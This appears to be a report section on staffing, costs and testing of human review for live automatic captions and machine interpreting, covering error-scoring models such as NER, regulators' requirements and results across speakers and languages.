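The service can show a warning, ask the speaker to slow down, or continue without review. A warning such as "Captions are not being checked at the moment" takes no effort to show and lets readers ask about anything important. It should appear only while it is true, because readers will probably learn to ignore a permanent notice.

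When a speaker slows down, the wait for review falls by a larger percentage than the speaking rate. If the lecturer drops from 150 words a minute to 110 and the recogniser's error rate stays the same, flags fall from 21 a minute to about 15. With two operators, the mean wait falls from 1.5 seconds to 0.6. In a 20-second pause, they can clear about 12 flags. This is practical in a classroom or clinic, but not in a live broadcast.

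There is some evidence that unreviewed captions are acceptable in good conditions. When Thompson and colleagues asked deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers to rate clips from live television, automatic captions scored about the same as the broadcasters' own, most of which were probably made by people. But operators are most likely to be overloaded when the sound is bad, which is also when unreviewed captions are worst.

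Before the event, the service should decide which sessions may continue without review when no operator is free. A general lecture probably can. In a discussion of medication, until an operator is free, the speaker should stop or write down the dose. The service can also refuse an eleventh lecture when its operators can only just cover ten.

### Supply, pay and short-notice help

The United States had about 17,700 jobs for court reporters and live captioners combined in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*. About a quarter of these workers were self-employed. The bureau expects no job growth by 2034 but about 1,700 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave.

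Court reporters and simultaneous captioners earned a median of $67,310 a year, or $32.36 an hour, in May 2024. The median was about $75,000 in state and local government and $51,290 in business support services, which probably includes many captioning companies. Wagedex's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners Salary*, which republishes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2025, puts the median at $72,420, up 7.6% from a year earlier. Interpreters and translators earned a median of $59,440 in May 2024.

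Customers pay much more than the hourly wage. *Real-Time Captioning with the Crowd* (Lasecki and Bigham, 2014) puts the price of a stenographer as high as $300 an hour. According to Haynes, on-site medical interpreters cost roughly $45 to $150 an hour or more in 2025, with minimum charges.

Interpreting companies may list a language that few of their interpreters speak, so patients who need a rare language can face long waits. Demand is also hard to predict. The Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that matching staff to demand was difficult because a few members with high needs could cause a brief spike.

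Neither Erlang C nor the average speed of answer that interpreting companies report includes time spent in automated menus. Gans and colleagues reported that callers could spend an average of 30 seconds identifying themselves in an automated menu, then wait only a few seconds for an agent. A handover that skips the menu could therefore save more time than adding an interpreter would.

Breaks increase the number of operators a service needs. Conference interpreters usually work in pairs and swap every 20 to 30 minutes. If caption operators did the same, 13 working positions would need 26 people. If each operator instead had 15 minutes off in every hour, the same positions would need 18.

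Research on caption editing gives only rough guidance on staffing. Takagi and colleagues estimated that two skilled editors or four less skilled ones could caption a meeting, based on meetings in which the recogniser got at least 29% of the text wrong. Kuhn and colleagues used groups of three because earlier research had found that untrained typists needed at least that many. Those editors worked through all the text, so the figures don't show how many editors a service needs if they check only flagged words.

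### Standby staff or full human service

The table compares the wages for ten simultaneous lectures, assuming everyone earns $32.36 an hour. It leaves out breaks, overheads and software, and the machine rows also leave out missing words.

| Arrangement | People for ten lectures | Wages per lecture-hour | Errors left per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 21 flags a minute | 13 | $42 | 4.0 |
| Check about seven flags a minute (low threshold) | 6 | $19 | 6.1 |
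| Check only numbers, names and negations | 3 | $10 | 8.7 |
| One human captioner for each lecture | 10 | $32 | 3.0 |

The last figure assumes 98% accuracy, which professional captioners usually reach in good conditions. If editors and captioners earn the same, checking all 21 flags costs more than human captioning and leaves more errors. Checking them all would be cheaper only if editors earned less than about $25 an hour.

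Checking only numbers, names and negations cuts the number of operators far more. It leaves nearly all the errors on the screen but catches many of those most likely to do harm. The figure of three people assumes that each lecture has six such words a minute and that the recogniser gets 6% of them wrong.

A service could keep captioners on standby to take over failing sessions. If each lecture needed one for 5% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, two captioners would be enough for ten lectures about 99% of the time. With the three people who check high-risk words, the service would need five staff, half as many as a full human service. The two captioners would be idle three quarters of the time, and would often take over lectures they hadn't been following.

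For telephone interpreting, the saving depends on how many calls AI can handle without a person. At $3.50 a minute, in the middle of the range Haynes reports, a ten-minute call with a human interpreter costs $35. If AI costs 60% less, as vendors claim, the same call costs $14. But if the AI hands over after three minutes and the interpreter needs nine because the parties repeat themselves, the call costs $35.70, slightly more than using a person throughout. If one call in five is handed over like this, the average cost is about $18, roughly half the price of human interpreting.

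These prices suit a clinic that needs an interpreter only occasionally, because the interpreting company pays for the idle time. A clinic with steady demand might do better with an interpreter on site. At $100 an hour, an on-site interpreter becomes cheaper than the telephone once patients need more than about 29 minutes of interpreting per hour in the same language.

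## How a complete review system is tested

A service can have useful flags, skilled editors and enough staff, and still leave most of the harmful errors on the screen. Suppose a series of lectures produces 100 caption errors that could mislead a reader. The software flags 70% of them. Operators reach 90% of those flags in time and correct 80% of the errors they reach. In 85% of cases, the correction appears before the line scrolls away. Each figure looks respectable, but readers see fewer than half of the errors corrected:

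100 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 43

The real result could be worse, because bad sound tends to cause all these failures at once. A test therefore has to track errors from the speaker to the audience.

### What to count

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Serious residual errors | Errors that change the meaning and remain after review, per 1,000 words spoken |
| Time to correction | Seconds from the spoken word to the right word on the screen, including the slowest cases |
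| Unflagged errors | Share of serious errors that no flag sent to an operator |
| Added errors | Correct words that an operator made wrong |
| Failed handovers | Handovers that came too late, lost speech or never happened |
| Operator load | Staff time per minute of speech, and the share of flags that expired |

Most of these require a careful transcript of the event. The transcriber should work from the audio without seeing the captions, since a plausible caption could influence what they hear. The log also has to keep the machine's text as it was before each edit. Otherwise, an operator who fixes 50 errors and adds 10 looks the same as one who fixes 40 and adds none.

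A log of handovers doesn't include missed ones. To find them, the tester has to set a limit in advance, such as two minutes with more than 12% of words wrong, and then search the sessions that stayed with the software for passages that exceeded it.

### Comparing arrangements at equal staff time

Operators will probably improve captions somewhat however the service assigns their work. To find out what confidence scores contribute, a tester has to compare assigning work by confidence score with other ways of using the same labour.

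The lecture used earlier had nine wrong words a minute, not counting missing words. With the low threshold, the software flags about seven words a minute, half of them wrong. If an operator takes six seconds to fix an error and two to dismiss a correct word, reviewing the flagged words takes 29 seconds per minute of speech. The table compares other uses of those 29 seconds.

| Arrangement | Average errors left per minute |
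|---|---|
| Machine only, with no staff | 9.0 |
| Operators check random words | 8.4 |
| Operators check low-confidence words | 6.1 |
| A human captioner in 48% of lectures, software alone in the rest | 6.1 |

Checking low-confidence words removes 2.9 errors a minute. Checking random words with the same labour removes 0.6, so the confidence scores account for only 2.3 of the 2.9. A test without random checking would attribute the whole improvement to the scores.

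Kuhn and colleagues avoided a similar mistake in their highlighting study by also testing editors without underlining. This comparison showed that the underlining had brought no overall gain.

A test that compares reviewing flagged words with reviewing random ones must give both the same staff time, rather than the same number of checks. Correct words take less time to check, and a random selection contains more of them, so in 29 seconds an operator can check about 13 random words but only seven flagged ones. Both methods should also send reviewers the same kind of item, whether single words or whole calls, and use the same release policy.

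The last two rows of the table have the same average but would feel very different to readers. Confidence routing leaves about six errors a minute in every lecture. The human captioners leave three a minute in some lectures, while readers in the others get nine. A tester should therefore report the range across sessions as well as the average.

Short tests can easily mislead. Suppose one arrangement leaves 0.5 serious errors a minute and another leaves 0.4. A 50-minute lecture would average 25 errors under the first and 20 under the second, but chance alone would typically shift the difference by nearly seven. A tester would need about 14 lectures under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if errors come in clusters. Testing both arrangements on the same recordings would reduce the number of lectures needed.

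### Scoring errors by severity

To count serious errors, evaluators need a shared definition of "serious". Many live broadcasters use the NER model, which subtracts points for errors according to their effect on the viewer:

NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deduction for edition errors, where the captioner leaves out or changes information, and R is the total for recognition errors, where the caption contains the wrong words. According to *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, the deduction is 0.25 for a minor error, which does not affect comprehension, and 0.5 for a standard error, which confuses viewers or omits information they need. It is 1 for a serious error, which gives viewers a new, believable and wrong meaning. There is no deduction for changes that lose no information, such as leaving out "you know".

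Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, publishes a version with a decision tree. The evaluator first asks whether the caption conveys the full meaning without interrupting the reader. If it doesn't, the next question is whether the caption presents false information that makes sense. If not, the evaluator decides whether the viewer has lost the main idea or a detail, and whether an odd word or missing punctuation mark interrupts reading. Here is an invented minute of the lecture, with 150 words in the captions:

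| Speaker | Caption | Error type | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take fifteen milligrams | Take fifty milligrams | False information | 1.0 |
| The effect fades overnight | The effect phase over light | Main meaning lost | 0.5 |
| Swallow the tablet with water | Swallow the tablet | Detail lost | 0.25 |
| Has anyone seen this before? | Has anyone seen this before. | Benign error | 0.25 |
| Well, you know, the dose is small | The dose is small | Correct edition | 0 |

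The deductions add up to 2, so the score is (150 − 2) ÷ 150 × 100, or 98.7. The usual pass mark is 98, so this minute of captions passes even though it shows a dangerous dose. At 150 words a minute, captions could contain three believable false statements every minute and still score exactly 98.

Under the Canadian guidelines, evaluators ignore how important the subject is, because they can't know what matters to each viewer. A wrong dose therefore counts the same as a wrong football result. A false statement also stops counting as false information if later captions correct it. Review systems should get credit for corrections, but the score does not reflect how long viewers had the wrong information. According to GALMA, a media accessibility observatory, assessors can comment on delay and ease of reading, but neither is part of the formula.

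NER scoring takes time and training. The University of Melbourne estimates that an evaluation can take 10 to 15 times as long as the programme. In a Canadian trial, evaluators with three hours' training gave inconsistent scores, but consistency improved after fuller training and certification. Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023) report that an attempt to automate the scoring had a 40% success rate. The automated system handled minor errors well but sometimes confused lost meaning with changed meaning, and that distinction matters most for safety. Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe have since presented an AI scoring tool called NER Buddy in *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (2024).

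VIME, a measure for captioned telephone calls, sorts errors by whether the user is likely to notice them. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) defines its four categories:

- Visible errors draw attention to themselves, as in "the effect phase over light".
- Invisible errors change the meaning but still read naturally, as when "not" disappears from an instruction.
- Minor errors are single words that neither change the meaning nor cause much confusion.
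- Essential errors put a wrong name, number, date or similar fact where the right one should be, such as "fifty" for "fifteen".

These categories suit a review system well because operators are most valuable for the invisible and essential errors. But VIME does not define weights for the categories, so two testers could get different totals from the same errors.

Automatic-Caption Evaluation (ACE) scores captions without a human judge. It uses a language model to estimate how predictable each spoken word was from its context and how far the caption's word differs from it in meaning. Losing "not" from "I am not allergic to penicillin" therefore worsens the score more than losing "am". In a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, ACE predicted participants' ratings of caption usefulness better than word error rate (WER) did. However, MITRE notes early research in which ACE and WER gave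 closely related results.

For live translated subtitles, a variant of NER called NTR deducts points for translation errors instead of edition errors. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) uses a simpler count for interpreting, in which five minor errors equal one major error, so an output with five major and ten minor errors scores 7. Ding chose the ratio after asking ten interpreters, and the main results held with a ratio of three or ten.

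### The MITRE working group

In 2023, MITRE brought together representatives of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, caption providers and researchers to work out how to test captioned telephone services. Under its framework, an independent organisation would play recorded conversations to each service through the telephone network. The speakers would talk without a script, although they could act out a situation such as a medical appointment. The recordings would stay secret while in use, so that no company could tune its recogniser or prepare its assistants for them.

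The mix of accents, topics and sound conditions would resemble that of real calls, with extra emergency calls because of their importance. But privacy rules make it hard to know what real calls are like. The group also wanted testers to publish confidence intervals and avoid basing policy on differences that could be due to chance.

Its delay measure runs from when the user hears a word to when the first caption for it appears, even if that caption is wrong. Testers would separately record how many corrections the service made and how long they took. They would also have to state whether they calculated WER for the first caption, the corrected one or both. Scoring both would show how much the corrections improved the text.

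The group kept WER for now because it is easy to explain, it gives the same result every time, and averaging over many calls partly makes up for its treating all errors alike. A replacement would have to match users' judgements better than WER, give consistent results across repeated tests and different kinds of call, and be affordable for hundreds of samples. NER and VIME depend on human judgement, which makes it hard for them to be consistent and affordable. ACE avoids that problem, but the group wanted more research on it.

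Members approved the testing framework unanimously but disagreed about word error rate (WER). Ten supported measuring WER and delay, and using surveys to assess formatting and non-speech sounds. Eight endorsed a statement by the Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning against using WER alone. Six did both, so the disagreement was mostly about whether WER is enough rather than whether to measure it.

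They also disagreed about openness, and neither of two proposals won consensus. Four members, all from caption companies, wanted the public to review the designs of FCC-funded studies before they began. Seven others, mostly from advocacy groups and universities, preferred a more flexible process.

This framework would show which service gives better captions but not why. A service with confidence routing might do well because of its recogniser or its assistants rather than the routing. Testing the effect of routing would require comparing versions of the same service that differ only in the routing rule.

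### What regulators require

| Service | Required or recommended quality |
|---|---|
| Canada, live English television | NER score of at least 98; average delay of no more than six seconds |
| Canada, live French television | 85% accuracy |
| Canada, live streaming | No accuracy level yet |
| United Kingdom, live television | "As accurate as possible"; average delay of no more than 4.5 seconds |
| United Kingdom, large streaming services | Draft code: case-by-case assessment |
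| United States, television | Accuracy, timing, completeness and placement, without a required score |

Canada used to require live English captions to match 95% of the words spoken. CRTC (2019) reports that every English-language broadcaster failed to comply. Captioners often paraphrase fast speech, and those who tried to keep every word fell behind and dropped long passages to catch up. The regulator replaced the test with NER, which became mandatory in March 2020. Each broadcaster checks two programmes a month, using ten minutes of live captions from each. One captioning company wanted a pass mark of 99, but the regulator kept the 98 used internationally.

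CRTC (2026) did not extend these levels to live programmes on streaming services, because it did not have enough information to justify them. It will monitor complaints and annual reports instead, although complaints leave out errors that viewers don't notice.

British rules rely more on judgement. Ofcom's *Guidelines on Providing Television and On-Demand Access Services* suggests that broadcasters use quantitative models to check accuracy and delay, but does not name a model or a pass mark. Under Ofcom's *[Draft] Tier 1 Accessibility Code* (2026), the regulator would consider the accuracy, timing and readability of subtitles, and how they describe sounds. Wiggin's *Two significant Ofcom consultation documents published* reports that Ofcom planned to publish the final code between October and December 2026, to take effect a year later. Ofcom's 2025 report on access services, *Television and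 on-demand programme services*, warns that AI-assisted subtitling needs careful assessment and continuing human oversight, but does not define how much oversight is enough.

In August 2026, the FCC's order *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (FCC 26-57) reduced paperwork, mainly for people who make programmes for public-access channels. They no longer have to register and certify their captions individually if the channel does it for them. The order does not set a new quality level or change captioning duties.

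None of these rules requires a service to report how many serious errors its flags missed or how long corrections took. A service with a good enough recogniser could meet the Canadian standard even if its review system added nothing.

### From recordings to live trials

The safest way to test a review system is to replay recordings at normal speed to a working recogniser and real operators. Every arrangement then receives the same sound, and the tester can prepare a correct transcript in advance. Operators must not be able to pause, and they should not hear the same recording twice. Testers can measure accuracy, delay and workload this way, but not how people respond to the captions. On a real call, a reader might ask the speaker to repeat a strange sentence, which isn't possible with a recording.

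Shadow running is closer to real use. The new system processes a live event while the audience still receives its usual service, so nobody depends on the test output. This shows how well the system handles real microphones and sudden bursts of flags, and whether it would have triggered a handover at the right time. It can't show whether the audience would have understood the new output better, and operators may take less care when they know nobody is reading it.

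Testers can also plant faults during a replay or a shadow run. They might mute three seconds of speech, remove "not" from a caption or disconnect an operator during a handover. They know where each fault is, so they can count the ones that the flags and operators missed without transcribing the entire event. Testers need many trials to measure rare failures, because even if operators catch all of 50 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

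Only a live trial can measure the effect on the audience. The service could assign events at random to confidence routing, random routing, software alone or a human captioner. The two routing rules need separate operators, because otherwise a burst of flags from one lecture would delay checks in another and make the rules harder to compare. Operators can swap rules halfway through the trial to even out differences in skill. A qualified interpreter should follow every medical conversation and step in if necessary, and the tester should count each intervention as a system failure.

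None of the studies described so far tested confidence routing live from end to end, with operators and an audience that relied on the result. Editors in Kuhn and colleagues' highlighting study did correct text in real time with doubtful words underlined, but the study had no audience and did not compare the underlining with randomly placed marks.

### Results for different speakers and languages

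An average can hide a group for whom the service fails. If 95 sessions have 0.2 serious errors a minute after review and five sessions with deaf speakers have 3.0, the average is 0.34, which looks acceptable. Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, found that accuracy varied widely even within university lectures and audiobook recordings. Across eleven recognisers, the word error rate in English averaged 7.0% but ranged from 0% to 53.8% on individual recordings.

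Routing can widen such gaps. If a recogniser is overconfident with a particular accent, fewer of its errors will fall below the threshold, and the speakers who most need an operator will get the least help. If its confidence is low throughout, it may flag more than the operators can check. A tester should therefore report flag recall, waiting times and remaining errors separately for each accent, noise level and language, and for deaf speech.

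MITRE's framework would include elderly speakers, children under eight and speakers with deaf accents. A test with the same mix of speakers as real calls would include too few people from some of these groups to assess. If 2% of calls involve a deaf speaker, a test of 300 calls would include only six of them. Testers can record more calls from small groups, report each group's results separately, and adjust the overall average to match real use.

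Passing a test in one language is little evidence that a system will pass in another. Tamayo and Ros-Abaurrea (2024), in *Speech-to-text Recognition for the Creation of Subtitles in Basque*, scored automatic captions for 97 minutes of Basque television news recorded in 2022. The average NER score was 94.6, or 96.1 not counting punctuation errors, so the captions would have failed a standard of 98 either way. Newer recognisers may do better, but a service would have to test them in Basque to find out.

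Results also depend on the kind of speech. Ding compared five commercial interpreting systems with 26 human interpreters, all working from English into Chinese. Two experts scored the machines' output from transcripts mixed with human ones, without knowing which was which. On a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, the strongest system beat 22 of the 26 humans on one part and 21 on another. On an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, it beat only three on one part and six on another.

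The source of the errors also differed: speech recognition caused four of that system's five major errors in one part of the speech, but only 18% in one part of the interview. Routing by the recogniser's confidence could therefore have worked well for the speech but missed most major errors in the interview, which usually came from misinterpreting correctly recognised words. One speech and one interview are too few to establish a general rule, but they show why a test should include both kinds. Ding did not measure delay or test whether listeners understood.

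### Asking the people who use the service

MITRE's working group called its lack of a large user survey "a significant weakness". It suggested that an independent research company survey a random sample of users, because people want different things from captions. Someone discussing medicines with a doctor may care most about accuracy, while someone on a sales call may need speed. Kuhn and colleagues' work includes ratings from deaf and hard-of-hearing readers that give some idea of how many errors people will accept, but those readers never used a live review system.

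Users can also help decide which errors are serious. During the Canadian consultation, a media consultancy described a funded project to train deaf and hard-of-hearing people as NER evaluators. They can do this work without hearing the programme because NER evaluation involves comparing two written texts.

Testers should check comprehension as well as satisfaction, since readers may be pleased with a fluent caption that is wrong. After a lecture or call, they should ask users specific questions, such as what dose the speaker stated or what the two people agreed to do. In an interpreted conversation, each person can explain in their own language what they understood, and a bilingual professional can compare the answers with a recording.
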